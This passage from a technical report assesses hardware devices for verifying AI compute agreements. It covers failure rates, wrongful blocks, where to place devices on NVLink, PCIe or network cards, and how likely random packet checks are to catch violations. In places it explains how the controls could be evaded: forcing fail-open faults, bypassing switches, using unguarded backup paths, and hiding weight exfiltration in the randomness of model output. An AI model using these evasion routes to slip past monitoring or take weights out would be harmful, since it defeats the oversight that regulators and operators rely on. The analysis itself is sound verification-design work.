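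*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches fail each month. The table converts all these results to failures per billion GPU-hours, assuming eight GPUs per server at Meta and one network link per GPU at Alibaba.

| Study | NVLink | PCIe | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | Not listed | 2,200 | 640 |
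| Lablup | 7,500 | 3,000 | Not counted |
| Cui and colleagues | 172,000 | 1,800 | Not counted |
| Alibaba, in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* | Not counted | Not counted | 780 |

Delta's NVLink figure is so high because it includes errors that did no harm. Jobs that encountered an NVLink error failed 66% of the time. Cui and colleagues say the others survived because the link checks for errors and resends data, but note that some jobs may not have been using NVLink much. They report only 23 job failures from NVLink errors, or about 1,300 per billion GPU-hours.

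If a second segment doubled the number of NVLink faults, Lablup's cluster would have had 22 failures instead of 17, an increase of 29%. The increase would be much smaller in a ByteDance cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, where NVLink errors make up 1.7% of all faults, according to statistics reproduced by Lablup. Doubling is also a pessimistic assumption, because many faults start in the switches. Reflection AI trained its Beam model on thousands of GPUs, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the company's NVLink faults to switch failures.

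### How one fault stops the job

In a ring all-reduce, each GPU needs data from its neighbour before it can take the next step. If one link stops, the GPU behind it waits, then the next one, until the whole ring is idle. Other groups of GPUs soon need results from that ring and stop too. Eventually a timer expires and software ends the job. On Beam, a bug in Nvidia's communication library hid network card failures from the training software, so jobs hung until this timer ran out.

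The operators then replace the faulty part and restart every GPU from the last saved copy of the model. Salpekar and colleagues report that this takes up to 10 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. At that scale they expect a failure every 18 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes, or 44% of the time, for training. Restarts on Beam typically took about an hour, including a period when training ran below full speed.

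### How often would the devices themselves fail?

Chip makers express reliability in failures per billion hours. If each of 100,000 GPUs has a device with a rate of 100, then

100,000 · 100 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.01 failures per hour

or one failure every 100 hours. That would add about 0.3% to the failures Meta expects at this scale. The rate of 100 is an assumption, but not an unusual one. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) uses the same figure for an array of lasers in an optical link.

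Microsoft has the closest field data for an inline device. *A Cloud-Scale Acceleration Architecture* describes 5,760 servers with an FPGA between the network card and the switch, so all network traffic passed through it. The FPGA could encrypt that traffic at the full 40 gigabits per second. Two FPGAs failed permanently within a month, which is about 480 failures per billion device-hours. With only two failures, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The links were also far slower than NVLink.

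The table shows how much training time would be lost with 100,000 devices at different failure rates. The last row shows the loss if the device added as many faults as NVLink had in Lablup's cluster.

| Failures per billion hours | Basis | Time between failures | Lost at 10 minutes each | Lost at 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Assumed | 100 hours | 0.2% | 1% |
| 480 | Microsoft's FPGAs | 21 hours | 0.8% | 5% |
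| 7,500 | NVLink faults at Lablup | 1.3 hours | 13% | 75% |

These losses exclude work done since the last saved copy, which the GPUs have to repeat. With hour-long restarts, even the Microsoft rate would use up Petrie and Aarne's 5% regulatory allowance, so fast restarts matter as much as reliable devices.

FPGAs can also fail because they store their circuit design in memory, where cosmic rays can flip bits. Microsoft measured one flip per 1,025 machine-days, which would be one every 15 minutes across 100,000 devices. Most flips do no harm, because only those in bits critical to the design cause errors, according to AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements*. Keller and Wirthlin estimate that 100,000 FPGAs in Denver would silently corrupt data once every 0.5 to 11 days.

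Silent corruption can take longer to deal with than a crash. In Meta's job, corrupted or invalid numbers caused 37 interruptions, which engineers took several hours to several days to trace to seven servers. A custom chip's logic is fixed in silicon, so bit flips can't alter its circuit design, but its buffers still need protection.

### Restarts, lost keys and updates

A link that has trouble reading its signal can retrain, meaning both ends adjust their settings again. According to Das Sharma, retraining a PCIe link to change its width stops traffic for tens of microseconds, and changing its speed takes milliseconds. These pauses can add up across the many links in a large cluster. If 100,000 GPUs had 18 links each, and every link retrained for 50 microseconds once an hour, there would be 500 pauses per second. If each pause held up the whole job, together they would take 2.5% of the time.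 Inline devices would split each link into two segments, and the second set of segments could add another 2.5%. The real loss would be smaller because some pauses would overlap or occur while GPUs were computing.

Frequent retraining can also cause a link to fail. NVIDIA's *Link Diagnostic Per Port* includes "too many link error recoveries" among the reasons for a port to go down. It also lists a recovery triggered by a "credit watchdog". The name suggests a timer that restarts the link when flow-control credits stop arriving. If so, a device that delayed credits for too long could trigger a recovery.

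Encryption makes some errors more disruptive. Ordinary bit errors are harmless because the link repairs them before the device checks the authentication tag. But if a packet disappears or changes inside a device, the tag or the packet count no longer matches. Under PCIe's link encryption, any such error invalidates the stream's key (Soni, 2021, *Verification of Integrity and Data Encryption(IDE) for PCIe Devices*). Traffic on that stream can resume only after both ends set up new keys.

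Setting up new keys would take longer in Petrie and Aarne's design because up to 71 receivers share each sender's key. Devices could shorten the interruption by agreeing on a spare key in advance.

Firmware updates also interrupt traffic. Fully reconfiguring one of Microsoft's FPGAs briefly took down the server's network link. A faulty update could cut the server off completely, so each FPGA kept a known-good configuration that it loaded at power-up. In an inline security device, that fallback must also be secure, or an attacker could cut the power to bring back an old version with a known weakness.

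Operators could install routine updates when a fault has already stopped the job. However, a buggy update could disable all the devices at once, and spares running the same firmware would not help.

### Wrongful blocks

A device that blocks traffic it cannot verify can stop a job even though all the hardware works. At the earlier rate of one false alarm per device per year, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a false alarm about every 5 minutes. That is more than three times as often as Meta expects failures at this scale.

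The acceptable error rate depends on how often the device makes a decision. At 6.6 billion packets per second for each GPU on NVLink 5, a device that judges every packet can misjudge at most one in 2.4 × 10²⁰ if there is to be only one wrongful block every 100 hours across 100,000 GPUs. A fixed rule, such as a list of permitted destinations, can meet this standard if the hardware works correctly, but a statistical judgement about the content cannot. If each device made only one decision an hour, it could be wrong once in 10 million decisions and still meet the same target.

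Mistakes in software and administration may be more common than misjudged packets. On Beam, login credentials expired mid-run and crashed the job. An inline device that needed regular permission to keep working could fail in the same way. Security checks can also reject legitimate files, even when one company supplies both. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* describes an integrity check that may reject Nvidia's own recovery package for GPU firmware. The GPU then keeps its old firmware, and customers who need the package have to ask Nvidia for a corrected one. This check blocks a firmware update, not training traffic.

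Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently if it detects tampering, at least where the device has to guarantee future behaviour, so a false alarm could destroy a working GPU. If one enclosure in a thousand did this by mistake each year, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose 100 a year. For checking past behaviour, they consider visible traces of tampering enough, which avoids this risk.

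### Remedies and what they do to the guarantee

Testing before deployment is the easiest remedy and does not weaken the guarantee. Faults tend to come from a few bad units. At Lablup, 3 of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. Reflection AI tests every new or repaired server for at least two hours, and inline devices could go through the same test.

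A sealed enclosure makes links harder to repair. Technicians often fix a network link by unplugging a module and plugging it back in, and NVIDIA's cable-testing tool recommends this when the error rate is high. If the connector is inside the enclosure, technicians cannot reach it without setting off the tamper protection. They would have to replace the whole unit or call in someone all parties trust.

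Spare links let a job continue after a fault. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* that link failures were the largest class of faults in a GPU cluster over ten months. Their software switches to a backup path when a network port fails, which they say cuts wasted GPU time by nearly 90%. The security guarantee still holds if a device also guards the backup path and already has the necessary keys. If the backup path were unguarded, an attacker could bypass the device by breaking the main link.

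Spares are less useful if one chip handles all 18 of a GPU's NVLink links, because its failure cuts them all. If three chips handled six links each, the failure of one would leave two-thirds of the bandwidth, if Nvidia's software could continue with fewer links.

Spare GPUs cover the failure of a whole device. Lablup kept 3 of its 63 servers in reserve, and Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems need 5–20% extra capacity to handle GPU failures. Meta divides the cluster into groups that each hold a copy of the model. When one group fails, the others continue, which cuts the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raises useful training time from 44% to 80%. Spare GPUs do not weaken the guarantee if their devices are approved in advance. If every replacement needed new approval from several governments, a 10-minute restart could take days. A limit on cluster size would also have to specify whether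 spare GPUs count.

The most difficult choice is what a device should do when it fails or cannot determine whether to allow traffic. A device that fails open lets traffic through, which keeps the job running. But an attacker could then deliberately cause a fault, for example by overheating the device or disturbing its power supply. At NVLink 5 speed, the 500 GB of weights from the earlier example could be copied out in just over half a second. Failing open is therefore unsuitable for protecting weights.

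For a limit on total computation, failing open may be acceptable, because an hour without monitoring on one GPU out of 100,000 adds almost nothing to what a developer could hide. The devices could record each gap, and the rules could allow gaps in up to, say, 0.1% of all GPU-hours. Auditors would count every gap as if the GPU had been breaking the rules at full speed. To record a gap, part of the device must still work after the fault, or a neighbouring device must detect the missing signatures.

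A device that fails closed preserves the guarantee but stops the job. It also lets a saboteur halt training by triggering a block. A compromise is to fail closed only for clear violations, such as a wrong key or an unapproved destination. In doubtful cases, the device would let the traffic continue, record the event and leave the decision to a slower check. This avoids most wrongful blocks but weakens the guarantee, because a violation can continue until that check is complete.

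## Where can the device sit at the lowest cost in speed and power?

A device that gates NVLink would slow traffic least and use the least power inside the GPU or the NVLink switch, because these chips already have the SerDes, but only Nvidia can build it there. Other companies can build a PCIe device or a modified network card, either of which would handle at most a seventh as much data as NVLink 5 carries. Neither can inspect the data that GPUs in the same rack send each other over NVLink.

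### Six positions

The table uses the speeds of NVLink 5 and PCIe Gen6.

| Position | Rate in each direction (GB/s) | Adds SerDes? | Who would have to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the accelerator die | 900 | No | Nvidia |
| Chiplet beside the die | 900 | Short-range only | Nvidia, or a partner for its own accelerator |
| Separate chip on NVLink | 900 | Yes, 72 lanes | A chip maker with access to Nvidia's protocol |
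| NVLink switch | 3,600 per switch chip | No | Nvidia |
| Device on PCIe | 128 | Yes, 32 lanes | Any capable chip maker |
| Network card | 100 | No | A card maker or cloud company |

A block on the GPU die handles data before the GPU's own SerDes sends it, so it adds only the cipher and the rule checks, which draw about 7 to 30 watts. Blackwell already has the cipher circuits, but it lacks an independent processor that controls the keys and that rival states can audit. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad expects future accelerators to have such a processor on the same die, much as Intel's chips contain a separate management engine.

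The main drawback of building the device into the chip is the delay. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in devices would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older ones in frontier development. Owners cannot build the device into chips they already have. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also warn that a flaw in the security hardware could force owners to replace the whole accelerator.

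A chiplet is a separate piece of silicon in the same package as the main die. If the NVLink SerDes move from the main die to the chiplet, the design doesn't need a second set. The data makes only one extra hop, between the two dies. At 0.19 to 1.3 pJ/bit, the range of the short links described earlier, that hop takes 3 to 19 watts on NVLink 5.

Petrie and Aarne also consider putting the interlock in the accelerator's memory, where memory makers could build it. It would have direct access to weights and gradients, but Rubin's memory runs at 19.2 TB/s, more than six times the reduced speed of NVLink 6 in both directions combined.

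A separate chip on the NVLink path uses the most power of any option, at 72 to 129 watts per GPU. Even a chip that only copies traffic adds considerable delay. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts the delay of current retimers for fast copper links at about 60 nanoseconds and expects more at NVLink 5's lane speed. PCIe Gen6 retimers add 7 to 12 nanoseconds. Retimers for fast copper links are slower because these links can lose up to 45 decibels, which leaves about one part in 30,000 of the signal's power. Standard retimers also have no output for the recovered bits, so their makers would have to add one.

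The NVLink switch already has the bits in digital form. Cankaya suggests modifying it to copy a sample of the traffic to a monitoring port, which would take little chip area and add no delay. The 18 switch chips in a rack could cover all 72 GPUs. But the switches are at the far end of the cables, so someone could bypass them by wiring GPUs directly to each other. The enclosure or the cameras would have to cover the cables too. If the GPUs encrypt NVLink, the switches also need the keys.

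On PCIe, an outside company can build the device without Nvidia's help, as the *ccAI* prototype showed. Petrie and Aarne describe an even simpler retrofit, a card in a spare PCIe slot that reads the GPU's memory directly. The card sits outside the link, so it adds no delay. However, its readings pass through several components that an attacker could manipulate, and Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks other companies' devices from reading the memory this way.

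### Is the network card good enough?

Petrie and Aarne favour the network card for retrofits partly because cards such as Nvidia's ConnectX-8 already encrypt up to 800 Gb/s. That is a ninth of NVLink 5's rate in each direction. The cards also have programmable processors and direct access to GPU memory. At the energy per bit estimated earlier, encrypting 800 Gb/s takes only about 1 to 3 watts.

Amazon offers some precedent for this, as it puts its own network cards in its 72-GPU racks and uses its Nitro cards as a security boundary between customers. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that large cloud companies have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, which would be costly to replace. They estimate that it would take 2 to 4 person-years to assess existing cards and 10 to 40 to design an open guarantee processor that card makers could include.

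Baker and colleagues analyse taps, devices that copy a link's traffic for inspection. They judge that tapping NVLink or the accelerator's memory would be "very difficult" because both carry terabytes per second, NVLink is proprietary, and the memory shares a package with the accelerator. Taps at the server level or higher, such as on network cards, handle around 100 GB/s. At these levels the specifications are more open and the parts are easier to replace, but the taps capture less of the computation.

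Both papers describe the network card as an easier place for the device than NVLink, but they differ on how much can be learned or controlled from there. Petrie and Aarne call the card a strong candidate for the main interlock, while Baker and colleagues warn that poor visibility may limit its value.

In the earlier example of 64 copies of a 70B model, each GPU sends about 1,200 GB over NVLink and 34 GB of gradients through its network card in each training step, so less than 3% of the bytes pass through the card. Those bytes are unusually informative, though. Cankaya notes that a single array of gradients reflects one or more whole batches of training data and is effectively unique, so an auditor can compare it with a rerun of the declared training. A card that can also read GPU memory would provide more information, but Petrie and Aarne leave open how reliable those readings would be.

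The network card seems good enough for policing very large training runs, because they don't fit in one rack. At the speed that Yin and Wang measured for a B300, 72 GPUs would take 28 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the limit in one of Petrie and Aarne's examples. Cankaya worries that a future copper-connected rack with 576 GPUs could train a model that counts as frontier today. At the B300's speed, 576 GPUs would need 3.5 years for 10²⁶ operations, but faster chips or a smaller model would shorten that. A single rack can already fine-tune a model or run a stolen one, and little of that traffic would pass through the card.

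The two papers also have different aims. Petrie and Aarne want a device that can control the accelerator, and a network card can stop a large run by withholding the keys that machines need to communicate. Baker and colleagues want evidence that a developer's declarations are true, which a tap can collect without blocking anything.

Cankaya, whose analysis Baker contributed to, would start even farther from the GPUs, at the edge of the data centre. By his estimate, 256 H100s serving a language model send only 0.77 Gb/s to the outside world, about a millionth of what their NVLink connections can carry. The parts for devices there would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's total cost. Taps on the storage network would come next, at 0.3–0.5%.

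Monitoring the edge costs little speed or power, but it can miss data hidden in a model's output. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 200,000 GPUs were all serving users, an operator could hide about 40 megabits per second in the random choices made in generating that output. That is enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. Most of this channel would disappear if auditors could reproduce the outputs exactly.

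### Do NVLink Fusion and UALink change this?

The NVLink chiplet described earlier is part of NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's programme for connecting partners' accelerators and host processors to its racks. According to Nvidia's slides, the chiplet connects to the partner's chip through UCIe, a standard interface between dies. A partner could put a security block on its own side of that interface. The block would receive all NVLink traffic before the SerDes sends it, and its designers would not need to know how NVLink works internally.

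This makes the chiplet position realistic for new accelerators from Nvidia's partners. It is of little use for Nvidia's own GPUs, which have NVLink built in. An outside company could try to build a relay from two NVLink chiplets with a security chip between them, but the slides describe the chiplet as a way to attach an accelerator, not as a replacement for a switch. A GPU connected to such a chiplet would probably not treat it as a switch unless Nvidia changed the firmware. The relay would also need as many SerDes as any other separate chip.

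According to the slides, Fusion racks can also use custom network cards, which supports Petrie and Aarne's proposal more directly. Nvidia's roadmap lists 1,600 Gb/s for the ConnectX-9 generation, so a replacement card would have to handle 200 GB/s, or about 13% of NVLink 6's reduced speed.

UALink is an open standard, so a government-backed project could build a UALink switch or relay with its own security processor. But UALink's lanes also run at 200 Gb/s, so a separate chip would use nearly as much SerDes power as one for NVLink 5. Nvidia's GPUs use NVLink, so UALink would only help with other companies' accelerators.

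### Ways to do less work per byte

A device can save power and bandwidth by not processing every byte, but most ways of doing this prevent it from blocking forbidden traffic in time.

A device can read data from a buffer without encrypting it, which avoids the authentication tags and saves the 7 to 29 watts that AES-GCM would use on NVLink 5. A separate chip would still use 58 to 77 watts for its SerDes, so the saving matters more on the accelerator die. Without encryption, anyone with access to the cable can read the data, and the receiver can't verify who sent it. A device that only reads the buffer can't stop traffic unless it has some other way to cut the link.

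Passive copying adds no electronics to the original link. An optical splitter diverts 5% or 10% of the light in a fibre to a monitoring device and adds practically no delay. This does not work for NVLink inside a rack, because those links use copper, and a fast signal on copper cannot be split passively. Even on fibre, the loss of light can cause faults. Cankaya calculates that the common single-mode fibre between groups of racks can tolerate a splitter, but expects a loss of only half a decibel to raise the failure rate measurably across a large data centre.

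In *Network Traffic Hashing*, the engineering firm Amodo places a hashing device behind such a tap and notes that designers must first decide how much of each packet to hash, from the whole packet to the payload alone. If the hash covers packet headers, nobody can reproduce it without header values that operators rarely keep. Encryption is a bigger problem because, in Nvidia's confidential mode, the hardware hides the keys even from the operator, so a passive copy may never be readable.

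Storing all the copied data is impractical. Baker and colleagues calculate that each tap would fill 1 TB in roughly 0.1 to 10 seconds. A GPU on NVLink 5 would fill it in 0.56 seconds, counting both directions. They therefore suggest logging random samples. Sampling 0.01% of that GPU's traffic would still produce 180 MB/s, or 15.6 TB per day.

For the fibres between groups of 256 GPUs, Cankaya proposes a splitter on every fibre and an optical switch that connects a randomly chosen fibre to the monitoring device. Sampling 0.01% of this traffic would cost about $25,000 per group, or 0.2% of the group's price. Checking whether the samples match the declared computation is harder, and Baker and colleagues call it an unsolved problem. Labelling each array with its job, layer and training step would make this much easier.

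Petrie and Aarne's Appendix C describes random checks of authenticity for devices that cannot encrypt everything:

1. When two devices set up a connection, one secretly sends the other a key and a random seed.
2. The seed determines which blocks of data will carry a genuine tag, on average about one in *N*.
3. The other blocks carry fake tags, so an attacker can't tell which ones matter.
4. The receiver checks a random selection of the genuine tags.

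Putting a genuine tag on only one block in *N*, and fake tags on the rest, cuts the cryptographic work by a factor of about *N*. It saves no bandwidth, because fake tags take up as much room as genuine ones. The cipher circuits also have to run constantly, since changes in their activity could reveal which blocks have genuine tags. The data is no longer secret, and an attacker who alters a few blocks will often succeed. Petrie and Aarne suggest always checking the most important blocks, such as messages between guarantee processors.

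*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes limiting bandwidth instead of inspecting content. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only enough outside bandwidth for the text that a model reads and writes. Suppose a group of 256 GPUs had an outside limit of 1 Gb/s, slightly more than Cankaya's estimate for serving a model. If two such groups trained a 70B model together, each would have to send about 140 GB of gradients per training step. This would take 19 minutes, compared with 6 seconds for a whole step in the earlier example.

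A bandwidth limit prevents violations without examining packets, but it does not restrict what happens inside the group. Training methods that exchange data less often would also make the limit less effective.

### How likely are random checks to catch a violation?

If a device checks a random share *q* of all packets and an attacker alters *k* packets, the probability of catching at least one is

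P = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

Suppose one packet in 50 carries a genuine tag and the receiver checks half of those, so *q* is 1%. An attacker who alters 300 packets has a 95% chance of being caught (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At 256 bytes each, those packets hold only 77 KB of data. The table gives the probability for other cases.

| Share of packets checked | 1 altered packet | 100 altered packets | 10,000 altered packets |
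|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

Random checks are therefore well suited to finding large violations. A secret training run moves billions of packets, so even very sparse checks would include many of them. The number of checks needed does not depend on the link's speed. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding a violation if 0.1% of the records are false. On NVLink, 3,200 packets of 256 bytes total less than 1 MB.

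The checks are much weaker against a forbidden command that fits into one packet, because the probability of catching it is only *q*. The formula also assumes that each packet has an independent chance of selection. A sampler that monitors one of 256 fibres at a time would have at most a 1 in 256 chance of catching a short burst on a single fibre, however many packets the burst contained. All these probabilities assume that the auditor recognises a false record when checking it.

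Even a check that detects theft usually comes too late to block it, because analysing a sample could take hours, and a thief could copy a whole model in that time. Sampling deters theft if the state or company responsible can be punished afterwards, but it cannot guarantee that weights stay inside the enclosure. A sensible compromise would be to keep filtering every packet's header, so that the device can still block unapproved destinations, and sample only the contents.

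### The four costs compared

The table compares the positions for NVLink 5 and PCIe Gen6. The bandwidth figures assume packets with 256 bytes of data. Every position includes encryption except the switch, which only copies traffic in this comparison. Encrypting NVLink in any of the first three positions also prevents in-switch reduction unless the switches are trusted. A device in any position that can block traffic can also block legitimate traffic by mistake.

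| Position | Delay per device (ns) | Bandwidth used by tags | Added power per GPU (W) | Added hardware faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the accelerator die | 2–23 | 2–6% | 7–30 | Few, no new link |
| Chiplet beside the die | Slightly more than on the die | 2–6% | 10–49 | Few, one short link |
| Separate chip on NVLink | 31–256 | 2–6% | 72–129 | At least 72 more chips per rack and a second segment on every link |
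| NVLink switch, copying only | 0 | None | Close to 0 | Few, no new link |
| Device on PCIe | 31–158 | 2–6% | 13–18 | One more chip and link segment per GPU |
| Network card | Close to 0 if the card already encrypts | None if the card already encrypts | 1–3 | Few, replaces an existing part |
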